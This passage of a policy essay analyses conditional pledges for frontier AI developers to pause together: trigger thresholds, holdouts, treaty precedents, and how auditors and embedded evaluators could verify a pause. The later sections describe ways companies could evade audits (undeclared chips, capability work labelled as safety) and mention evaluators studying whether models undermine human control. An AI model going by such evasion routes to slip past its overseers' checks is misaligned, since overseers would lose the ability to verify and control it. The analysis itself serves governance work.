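A drafter could instead require signatories to hold a minimum share of all frontier computing power, much as the Montreal Protocol required a minimum share of consumption. This gives large companies more weight, and computing power is a better measure of how fast a company could move. It would also make it easier to trigger a pause by American companies alone. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) emphasises that the United States has far more advanced chips, even though Chinese models are close behind on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in the previous year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. American companies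 could thus meet a requirement of 70% or 80% without a single Chinese signature, even with Moonshot only a few months behind them.

Shares are easy to distort as well. A company could buy chips to increase its influence over the trigger, or rent them through an affiliate to reduce its apparent share. Chips that the auditor doesn't know about, such as smuggled ones, make the signatories' share look larger than it is. If one company owns chips that another uses for training, the pledge needs a rule for whose share they count toward. For a pause on training, they should count toward the share of the company using them.

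### Adding new entrants

Any list needs a rule for companies that catch up later. Thinking Machines had no model in the index until July 2026, and its first entries were less than a year behind the lead. A drafter might add any developer that comes within eight points of the top score, but must also decide whether to change the number of developers that have to pause. If the list grows from six to eight and the pledge still requires four, half of the listed developers can keep working during a pause instead of a third. If the pledge requires all of them, a start-up with no interest in a pause can block one by improving its model enough to join the list.

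Companies could exploit either version. A company that wants the pause to begin could set up a second lab and have it sign, while an opponent could finance a new lab that refuses. A safer rule would count new entrants towards the threshold only if the existing signatories agree that they are independent. If a new entrant keeps working, the auditor should still report how close it is, so that the companies can consider this when deciding whether to continue the pause.

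### Published weights and government projects

A list of developers can't include everyone who might build on an open-weight model. A company that pauses its own work can't stop others from building on weights it has already published. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI safety institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and notes that users can remove the models' safeguards. Improving on a published model still takes computing power and skill, which rules out most users but not a well-funded rival.

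Signatories should therefore not publish the weights of their best models during the pause, or rush to publish them just before it. If one of the leaders did, every outsider able to continue the training would catch up immediately. This promise should bind companies from the day they sign. A company such as Moonshot, which published the weights of several earlier Kimi models, would give up more than Anthropic by making this promise.

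Government projects create a different problem, because a government can train a model in secret, won't appear in the index and can't sign a pledge among companies. The pledge can at least cover anything a signatory trains for someone else, so that signatories can't use a government contract to get around the pause. This matters in practice because companies and security agencies already work closely together. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A clause about contract work wouldn't cover a state laboratory that trains its own models, and only a promise by its government could stop it.

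### Which countries to include

Tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if nobody can reach a deal with China. American companies are probably the easiest coalition to assemble. Berkowitz reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), all endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September, while nobody in China did anything similar. The companies also answer to one government, which could eventually turn a pledge into law. But the time they gain can't exceed their lead over Chinese companies, which would be in a stronger position at the end of the pause than at the start.

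Anthropic's June essay sets a more demanding condition. As Goldstein quotes it, a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The September scores support this for any pause longer than about four months. Goldstein nevertheless thinks China is unlikely to take part, because it wants to erase the American advantage and has supported safeguards largely to slow the United States. One sign of cooperation is an agreement between the White House and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though a hotline would require much less of either country than a pause.

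Some people would restrain only one company. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that no company could use its lead to become dangerously powerful. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite, by using its best model for its own research and hindering others. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he said that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by restricting its own use of that model.

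This proposal is attractive because one company can act immediately, without waiting for enough rivals to sign. It would also reduce the power of whichever company is ahead, but it would do less to slow the frontier. In September, OpenAI was less than one point behind Anthropic, a gap it could close in about three weeks at the usual rate, and faster with access to Anthropic's model. Once OpenAI was ahead, it would become the restricted company, and Anthropic could use OpenAI's new model. The two companies would continue to take turns advancing the frontier. Meanwhile, the restricted company could do its research with a rival's model that was almost as good as its own. A company might also keep its best model private to avoid the top ranking. Howard's rule would cause a longer delay if one company were far ahead, because the others would first have to catch up.

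### Three trigger sets for late 2026

A pledge could take effect only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pause. This is the smallest set that includes every company with a recent score near the top, but it leaves out xAI, Meta and every Chinese developer. Moonshot could catch up in four or five months, so the pause should probably last no longer than three months. Each of the three companies has a leader who publicly endorsed a slower pace, which is much weaker than a promise to stop.

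**The pledge could require those three and either xAI or Meta.** Based on the September scores, adding a fourth American company wouldn't delay when the first outsider catches up, because that would still be Moonshot. But Google's sudden jump shows that such scores can be unreliable, and both xAI and Meta have the money to speed up. The three leaders would also lose fewer customers if a fourth company paused. Requiring both xAI and Meta would protect the leaders better, but then either could block the pause. Chinese developers would still be free to continue, so this set doesn't justify a much longer pause.

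**The pledge could require those five American companies plus Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.** If all eight stopped, Z.ai would probably catch up in about nine months, judging by the September scores. Thinking Machines would follow a month or two later, and ByteDance and Tencent could be closer than either. Requiring any two of the three Chinese companies, rather than all three, would make the pledge easier to complete, but if Moonshot didn't sign, the pause would again last only 4.4 months. Requiring all eight would make the pledge hard to complete. Even if each company independently had a 90% chance of signing, the chance of getting every signature would be only 43%.

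A pledge could combine the first and third sets. The three American leaders would pause for three months and extend the pause to nine months only if the other five companies joined before the first three months ended. If none did, the leaders could resume training with some of their lead intact.

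## Dealing with developers who hold out

If a pause requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all to join, any one of them can block it by refusing. The other two could then offer the holdout something in return, pressure it, change the terms or pause without it. Which of these makes sense depends on why it refused.

### Three reasons to refuse

The developer may expect a pause to leave it worse off. In an earlier example, the leading developer would lose 22 by pausing and gain only 20 from a pause by all five, so it would be 2 worse off than with no pause.

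A developer may hold out because it hopes to free ride. An ordinary developer loses 10 by pausing, so it comes out 10 ahead if all five developers pause but 16 ahead if only the other four do.

Or the developer may be a bargainer, meaning that it wants payment for a signature it would give anyway. If the pause can't happen without this developer, it gains 10 by signing without payment, but it might get more by pretending to be reluctant.

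Miceli (2009) argues that free riders and holdouts need different remedies. A government can tax free riders and force a holdout to sell land in the path of a road, but AI companies have neither power over one another.

All three types refuse when they expect the pause to happen without them. Their reasons only become visible once the pause depends on them.

| | Would lose by pausing | Free rider | Bargainer |
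|---|---|---|---|
| If its signature is the last one required | Refuses | Signs | Refuses until it gets paid or time runs out |
| What it asks for | A shorter pause, exemptions or compensation | Nothing, and it may praise the pause | Often something unrelated to the cost of pausing |
| As more rivals sign | Its position stays the same | It loses interest, unless its signature becomes essential | Its demands grow |

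A clever holdout will describe its demand as compensation for what it would lose by pausing, so outsiders should compare the loss it claims with what they know of its business. For example, a company about to release a major model has more to lose from a pause than one that released its model last month.

A developer may also accept the pause but object to the inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two rival countries. Each is better off joining only if mutual compliance, minus the burden of monitoring, is worth at least as much to it as racing. In the five-developer model, even an ordinary developer would refuse if inspections lowered its payoff by more than 10, perhaps by exposing trade secrets. Its rivals could then get it to sign by changing how the auditor works, without paying it anything. They can't relax the inspections too far, though, because in the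 same model weak monitoring makes cheating worthwhile.

### What the last signature is worth

Suppose a pause requires all five developers to sign, and four have. Each of the five gains 10 if the fifth signs and nothing if it refuses. The other four therefore gain 40 in total from its signature and could pay up to 40 for it. If the four bargain as a group and split the total gain of 50 evenly with the fifth, each side gets 25. The fifth already gains 10 from the pause, so the four pay it 15 and are left with 6.25 each.

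If four signatures are enough, four developers can pause without the fifth and get 6 each. If the fifth also signs, the other four gain another 4 each, or 16 in total, and the fifth loses 6. Any total payment to the fifth between 6 and 16 can therefore leave all five better off, and a payment of 11 splits the net gain evenly between the fifth and the other four as a group.

When the requirement drops from five developers to four, the most the fifth developer could charge for signing falls from 40 to 16, but the price under an even split falls only from 15 to 11. The even-split price falls less because the fifth developer now gains 6 by refusing, whereas it would lose 10 if all five had to sign.

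When several developers hold out, their combined demands can exceed what the pause is worth to the others. If two of five developers each demand 20, the other three would have to pay 40 for a pause worth a total of 30 to them, and the pause fails even though all five wanted it.

Signatories also weaken their position by spending money before the last developer signs. *Holdups and Holdouts* makes this point about investors who have to buy an input after sinking money into a project, and adds that an investor who sees this coming may never start. If the four signatories have each spent 3 on preparations, the pause is worth only 28 to them net of that spending. They would still pay up to 40 for the last signature, because refusing wouldn't recover the 12 they have spent.

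### When a threat is credible

A developer that gains from the pause can make only a weak threat to hold out. If everyone knows the payoffs and the four refuse to pay, it will sign on the last day, because signing gives it 10 and refusing gives it nothing. To get paid, it needs its rivals to doubt that those are its payoffs, to be in more of a hurry than it is, or to believe that it cares about more than this one pledge.

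Doubt can be enough by itself. Suppose the four can't tell whether the fifth developer is a bargainer or would really lose by pausing, in which case it needs a payment of T. If they pay, they get the signature and keep 40 − T. If they refuse, a bargainer signs for nothing, but a developer that would really lose stays out and there is no pause. With a probability q that it would really lose, refusing is worth 40(1 − q) to the four. Paying is therefore better when

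q > T/40

The leading developer needs only 2, so the four should pay if they think there is more than a 5% chance that it would really refuse to pause without the payment. If it demanded 20, that chance would have to be above 50%, so a developer will usually get what it asks for if the demand is small.

The ability to wait matters too. In economists' standard model of two parties making alternating offers, the one that loses less from delay gets the larger share. If the four lose proportionally twice as much from delay as the fifth does, the fifth gets two-thirds of the 50, which means a payment of about 23. Developers keep training until the trigger is met, so delay mostly hurts those that think a pause is urgent. A company that has publicly said that time is short can't easily pretend otherwise to its rivals. A developer catching up may even gain from delay.

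A developer that expects to negotiate over later pledges might also accept a loss of 10 now so that its rivals believe its next threat. The signatories can discourage such threats by building a reputation for never paying. Publicity probably helps them, because a company that has praised the idea of a pause won't want to be known for preventing it.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, known as Annex I parties. To take effect, it needed 55 parties to ratify it, including Annex I parties that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to Egenhofer (2003), in *How EU can give Russia a nudge on Kyoto*, negotiators designed the 55% rule to deny the United States a veto. The table in UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997) gives the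 United States 36.1% of those emissions. The other Annex I parties had the remaining 63.9%, which was 8.9 points more than the rule required.

But if the United States stayed out, any country with more than 8.9% would have a veto. President Bush withdrew American support in 2001, which gave Russia a veto because it had 17.4%. Without Russia, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5%. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of a veto.

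Russia seemed to have little reason to refuse to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol limited its emissions to their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about 30% between 1990 and 2000, so Russia could sell the allowances it didn't need. Åslund (2004) wrote in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* that ratifying would cost Russia nothing. He called the protocol a "big, valuable card" in Russia's talks with the European Union about joining the World Trade Organization (WTO).

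Russia's prime minister announced in September 2002 that the country would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but it took two more years to do so. Meanwhile, President Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the limits would hold Russia's growth to 1.25% a year. Most economists disagreed with him. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, think Putin let such critics carry on partly to keep other countries uncertain and win concessions from them. He may also have wanted to find out whether the critics were right.

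On 21 May 2004, the European Union backed Russia's entry to the WTO and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels (AFP, *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge*, 2004). Putin told reporters that the EU "has met us halfway" and promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol (DW, *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*). Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004 and handed the ratification to the UN, which took the protocol past the 55% emissions threshold required for it to take effect (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*). It took effect in February 2005.

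Russia may have agreed to ratify Kyoto in return for EU concessions, but this is less certain than the dates suggest. According to European Sources Online, Putin denied that there was a formal bargain, and EU officials said the Russians never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. But Russia's envoy to the EU had said publicly that month that ratification depended on satisfying Russian interests, and gave the WTO as an example. An economist at the campaign group Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave way on gas prices. The two issues were probably linked, but the EU may have conceded little, as Åslund thought its demand on gas was poorly founded anyway.

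The EU had made similar offers to others. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a study of how countries came to ratify the treaty, found that European countries offered most participants incentives, such as EU membership.

Russia did little with the Kyoto Protocol after joining. It was the last Annex I country to submit a full inventory of its emissions, in 2007. By 2008 it was reluctant to accept binding limits for the years after 2012 (Korppoo, 2008, *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime*). A company that signs a pledge to get a payment may likewise do the minimum and then resist an extension.

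### The test ban's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated the treaty, as Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists only 35 of the 44. The other nine are:

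- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified;
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which haven't signed;
- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate voted against the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

If the 44 states had decided independently, each would have had to be 98.4% likely to ratify for the treaty to have an even chance of taking effect. A slightly looser rule wouldn't have helped. American negotiators suggested requiring 95% of the listed states, or 42 of the 44. Even an 80% requirement would mean 36 states, one more than have ratified.

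The length of the list isn't the main problem either. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the negotiations, explains that the treaty's real targets were the five recognised nuclear powers and three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Israel and Pakistan. If the clause had named only those eight, six would still be missing, because only Britain and France have ratified.

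Johnson asks how India, the most reluctant participant in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty talks, ended up with a veto. India had demanded that the nuclear powers commit to eliminating their weapons within ten years, a much larger concession than the EU made to Russia over the Kyoto Protocol. Britain, France, Russia and China wanted a clause that would keep the treaty from taking effect unless it bound India, Israel and Pakistan as well as themselves. But a veto gives a state no reason to want the treaty, and India objected to the clause.

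A developer might refuse to sign a pledge even if it wouldn't be bound until its rivals joined, because signing would relieve the pressure on a rival to do the same. Pakistan still hasn't signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although some negotiators had hoped it would feel safe signing first because the treaty couldn't take effect without India.

### A veto written in points

A weighted clause can give one party a veto without naming it. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* would let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from customers within their borders. To take effect, it needs ratification by 30 states with at least 60% of the parent companies it would initially cover, according to a summary by the OECD. That share is measured as 600 of 1,000 points, and the United States holds 486, as reported in OECD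 Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*. All other countries together hold 514 points, 86 too few to bring the convention into force without the United States.

American ratification of the OECD's tax convention would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Countries couldn't yet sign the convention when the OECD published its text in October 2023, according to EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023). In January 2025, President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States.

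A requirement of 500 points would have removed the American veto. But if the United States had stayed out, the others would have had only 14 points to spare, so any of them with more than 14 would have gained a veto, as Russia did under Kyoto.

### Making members replaceable

A drafter can check for this problem by removing the developer most likely to refuse and recounting how many of the others could each block the pledge alone. For example, if a pledge needs "four of the six, including B and C", only B and C can block it alone at first. If two of the other developers refuse, each of the remaining four can block it.

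Letting a pledge take effect despite more refusals reduces the concessions each holdout can demand, but it encourages developers to free ride on others' pauses. This approach also only works if developers are similar enough to replace one another. A pledge that accepted Nvidia's signature in place of Google's would remove Google's veto, but it would defeat much of the purpose of pausing because Google could continue its AI development.

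### Deadlines after which the threshold drops

Suppose a pledge needs signatures from all five developers to take effect before 1 March, but only four after that. The lower threshold is meant to stop a developer that is holding out for better terms from blocking the pause forever, but it also gives a developer that would otherwise have signed a reason to refuse. That developer gets a payoff of 10 if it signs now, and 16 if it waits and the other four pause without it. If two developers wait, there is no pause until one of them signs.

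The drafter can avoid this by making the fallback pause shorter. If gains and losses are proportional to the pause's length, a half-length pause by four developers gives the outsider only 8, so it does better by signing. Any fallback shorter than five-eighths of the original length has this effect. For a six-month pause, a three-month fallback would be short enough.

| If the fifth developer refuses | It gets | Most the other four would pay | Payment with an even split |
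|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Four pause for half as long | 8 | 28 | 13 |
| Four pause for the full length | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The short fallback is a compromise that saves part of the pause if the fifth developer refuses to sign. A willing developer prefers to sign under this arrangement, but it can still ask for a payment.

The fallback also has to remove the veto. American negotiators on the test ban suggested that a conference, two years after the treaty opened for signature, could waive the missing ratifications, but only if all five nuclear powers had already ratified. Mexico called this condition "multi-hostage taking". It would prevent the conference from meeting today, because ratifications from China, Russia and the United States are missing.

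### Paying for a signature

Besides cash, companies could offer a holdout access to their models, computing credits, patent licences, or a share of their safety research. They could also cover its auditing costs or give it a seat on the body that oversees the auditor. A government or foundation could pay instead, so that rivals wouldn't have to pay each other. Both these incentives and pauses that depend on one another may break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that one arrangement of this kind "may function like a coordinated output restraint".

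The main danger is that paying one developer encourages the others to hold out. To prevent this, a drafter could publish a formula before anyone signs and forbid all payments outside it. The formula would use a fund to compensate developers for unusually large losses from pausing. The leading developer could then get slightly more than the 2 it needs, while a developer with ordinary losses that held out only to bargain would get nothing. Companies would exaggerate their losses, so an auditor would have to check the claims.

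Payments should arrive in instalments during the pause, so that a developer that resumes training loses the rest. Paying in computing power is risky, because the holdout could use it to train new models during the pause or as soon as it ends.

### Penalties for staying out

When four signatures are enough, an ordinary developer gains 6 by staying out, so a penalty of more than 6 would make it sign. The leading developer gets 16 outside the pause and −2 inside it, so the penalty would have to exceed 18. Penalties are therefore better suited to free riders than to developers that would suffer a net loss inside the pause.

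The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a mild penalty can work. It would take effect once any 65 countries ratified it, so the United States couldn't block it. According to Johnson, the Clinton administration overcame opposition in the Senate by arguing that the country would miss out on important posts and decisions if the convention started without it. The United States ratified it in April 1997. A pledge could similarly reserve seats on its oversight body for companies that sign before the pause begins.

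Customers could stop buying from a developer that refuses to sign, its staff could refuse to work on new models, and governments could exclude it from contracts. But its models become more useful to customers as they pull ahead of those of the paused companies, and staff who leave in protest might find work at another developer that hasn't signed. Government penalties could be more effective, but they can invite retaliation. Canada, for example, dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. If Washington penalised Chinese developers for refusing to pause, Beijing could respond by forbidding them to sign. A company that signs only under pressure also has a reason to look for a way out of the pledge.

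### Starting without the holdout

Signatories can start carrying out some parts of an agreement before everyone has signed. The nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. The recognised nuclear powers have also observed voluntary moratoria on testing since the 1990s. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

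Voluntary restraint is easier to abandon than a binding ban. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. It also reports a UN official's warning that any resumption of testing could trigger tests by other countries and an arms race. Many governments at a 2025 conference on the treaty said that moratoria can't replace a binding ban.

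AI companies could likewise set up the auditor and report their largest training runs while they wait for a holdout. This requires little and makes the pause easier to start later. Pausing without the holdout is a bigger step, because an ordinary developer then gets a payoff of 16 for refusing. If signatories reveal in advance that they would pause anyway, they encourage developers to refuse.

### When a veto is justified

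A pause without a key rival can be worse than no pause. When four of the five developers pause, each gains 16 and gives up 10. If the fifth developer's work destroys more than 6 of that gain, for example by producing the dangerous system that the others had delayed, the four would have been better off if nobody had paused. The public might be worse off too, especially if the fifth developer is the least careful. In that case, the veto only prevents a pause that wasn't worth having.

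Britain's ambassador to the test-ban talks, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that the countries that mattered would join. Johnson replies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect without China and France and grew strong enough to attract them later. But that took 22 years, and developers who pause AI development can't wait that long for a missing rival.

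A drafter should give a developer a veto only if its refusal would make the pause pointless or harmful, judging by how quickly it could catch up with the developers that paused. In the autumn of 2026, Google could have overtaken its paused rivals within two months, so it was reasonable to make even a three-month pause depend on Google. Meta was about six months behind, so a three-month pause could probably have worked without it, and the drafter didn't need to give it a veto.

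## Starting, checking and ending the pause

Once a drafter has chosen how many developers must sign a pledge, and which ones, the companies can sign it openly, one at a time, or all at once. They can also send sealed signatures to a trustee, who reveals them only if there are enough to start the pause.

### Collecting signatures

Open signing lets every developer see who has joined and how many signatures are still needed. In the five-developer model, this works well if all five must sign. The last developer gains 10 by completing the group, so it signs, and the others can safely sign earlier because they know it will. With a threshold of four, openness helps a free rider, because the first developer to decide can refuse and leave the other four to pause without it.

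The first company to sign openly takes the largest risk. It tells its investors and staff that it is prepared to stop, perhaps months before any rival signs, and some of them may leave even if the pause never happens. The last company to sign takes hardly any risk, and it can ask for payment because everyone knows only its signature is missing.

With sealed signing, a law firm or an auditor collects signatures in secret until a deadline. If there are enough, it publishes all the names together. Otherwise it destroys the signatures and announces only that there were too few. This spares early signers the publicity of a failed pledge, and the last company to sign can't be sure that it is the last.

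Sealed signing matches the earlier calculation, in which all five developers decide at once and the chance of a pause is 74% with a threshold of four and 18% with a threshold of three. In theory, open signing would make a pause certain with either threshold, but only if the developers decide in a fixed order. Real companies can all wait for another to sign first until the deadline passes.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because any company can claim to have signed a pledge that failed. The trustee could give each signatory a receipt to publish if the pledge fails, but companies without one would then stand out.

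If the companies sign simultaneously, none of them has to go first. They can meet in one room, or their lawyers can hold the signature pages and release them together, as they often do in mergers. This suits a short list of named companies, because they have to agree on the text and the date beforehand. But those talks reveal who is keen and who is reluctant, so a holdout can still bargain before the signing.

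### A pledge for laboratory staff

A trustee could also publish the number of signatures without the names. A proposal from May 2026 would publish such counts for pledges by AI researchers instead of companies. Researchers would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N people at each laboratory promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show the count for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A". The provisional list of laboratories was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

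Requiring N people at each laboratory lets the staff of any one laboratory veto the pause. The proposer listed other problems. Researchers who walk out could lose their jobs, and those on an American H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face scrutiny from their government. The website would have to confirm that signatories work where they say they do, and the proposer knew of no way to check a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner.

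One reader doubted that a walkout would slow progress much, since progress may depend more on chips than on people. The proposer accepted that researchers may be losing their chance to make a difference. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, which supports this worry because Anthropic could keep using Claude after a walkout.

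The proposer thought even a failed pledge would be informative. A high count would show that many researchers would give something up to slow down, while a low one would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

### What has to stop

Whoever holds the signatures can declare when there are enough. Certifying that the companies have then stopped is much harder, and the pledge must first define what counts as stopping.

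A limit on the size of training runs, the obvious way to define a pause, would weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit six months into the pause would produce a model that would have needed about 1.7 times as much computation at the start.

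AI models now do much of this research. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude made it about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic warns that training a full-sized model would not speed up by that much. Still, if companies stopped only their large training runs, they could spend the pause collecting improvements and then apply them all at once.

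In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett warn about this sudden jump. They would stop the training and release of dangerous models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and halt publication of related research. They are less certain about stopping the research itself. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so they suggest limiting the data and computing power such work can use and capping the capability it may add.

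| Work | Evidence that it has stopped | What an auditor might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip and power records, visits to data centres | Rented or undeclared chips, runs split into parts |
| AI research by AI models | Logs of internal use, interviews with staff | Capability research presented as safety research |
| Releases | Public announcements, customer contracts | Private access for a government or a single customer |

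A pledge to stop only releases would be the easiest to check, but it would hurt the companies commercially while letting them keep building more capable models in private.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders in, on different terms.

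Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is probably the hardest thing for a pause auditor to check. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence.

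These terms might be good enough for a pledge. Rivals mainly need the auditor's verdict on whether a company has stopped, which would reveal few secrets. The contract should forbid companies from redacting or delaying the verdict. Six people with the same access as employees could probably tell whether Anthropic was doing a large training run, since many employees would know about one.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November:

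- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
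- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of this work is about whether training has stopped. METR could probably confirm that the run it was examining had ended, because it can sample saved copies of the model, but it couldn't rule out a second run elsewhere in the company. Apollo's four months would also end before a six-month pause did.

The rules on talking to staff are a bigger obstacle. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So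 if an engineer revealed that OpenAI had secretly resumed training, Apollo might be able to say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

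Full access matters more for a pause than for ordinary safety testing, because a company can break its pledge without releasing anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders who test only the finished model cannot see what happened during training or internal use.

### Checking the chips

To confirm that a company has no secret training runs, an auditor has to account for the company's chips, because checking the declared runs isn't enough. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what this would involve. They wrote it for governments, with the United States and China in the lead.

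The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. Governments would enforce these limits through three checks on chips:

1. **Where existing chips are.** Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.
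2. **Where new chips go.** So few companies make advanced chips that governments could follow them from the factory.
3. **What the chips are doing.** Inspectors would find out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, at first by being physically present.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so hiding a few chips would achieve little.

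An auditor working for companies could copy parts of this, such as comparing the chips each signatory bought or rented with those it declared, and checking its electricity bills. It couldn't search, as an intelligence agency might, for chips that a company had hidden abroad under another name. The third check would be difficult even at declared sites, because a model trained with reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of answers during training, which can look much like serving customers.

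### Pausing when a model fails a test

Under the pledges described so far, a pause starts because enough developers have signed. In the scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, it starts because somebody has found a dangerous model. There are five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
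3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard, possibly a stricter one than the standard it failed.

The scheme comes in four versions, and a participation threshold could be added to two of them.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Where a participation threshold could go |
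|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Nowhere, because nobody has promised anything |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | In their joint contract |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | In each developer's contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Unnecessary, because the law binds every developer in the country |

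Alaga and Schuett eventually want a legal requirement, but they find the mutual auditor particularly promising in the meantime. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now METR, could fill that role. METR has since come fairly close to trying it. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but a mutual auditor would also be able to order all four to pause.

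Adding a participation threshold would give the scheme two triggers. Developers would have no obligations until, say, four of them had signed with the auditor. After that, any failed test would start a pause.

A pause that starts only after a failed test may never come, which makes signing less daunting but also less valuable. If there is a 50% chance of a failed test, every gain and loss in the five-developer model halves, so the best threshold stays the same. But if auditing costs each developer 1, nobody would gain by signing when the chance is 10% or less, because a pause worth 10 to each developer would then be worth at most 1 on average.

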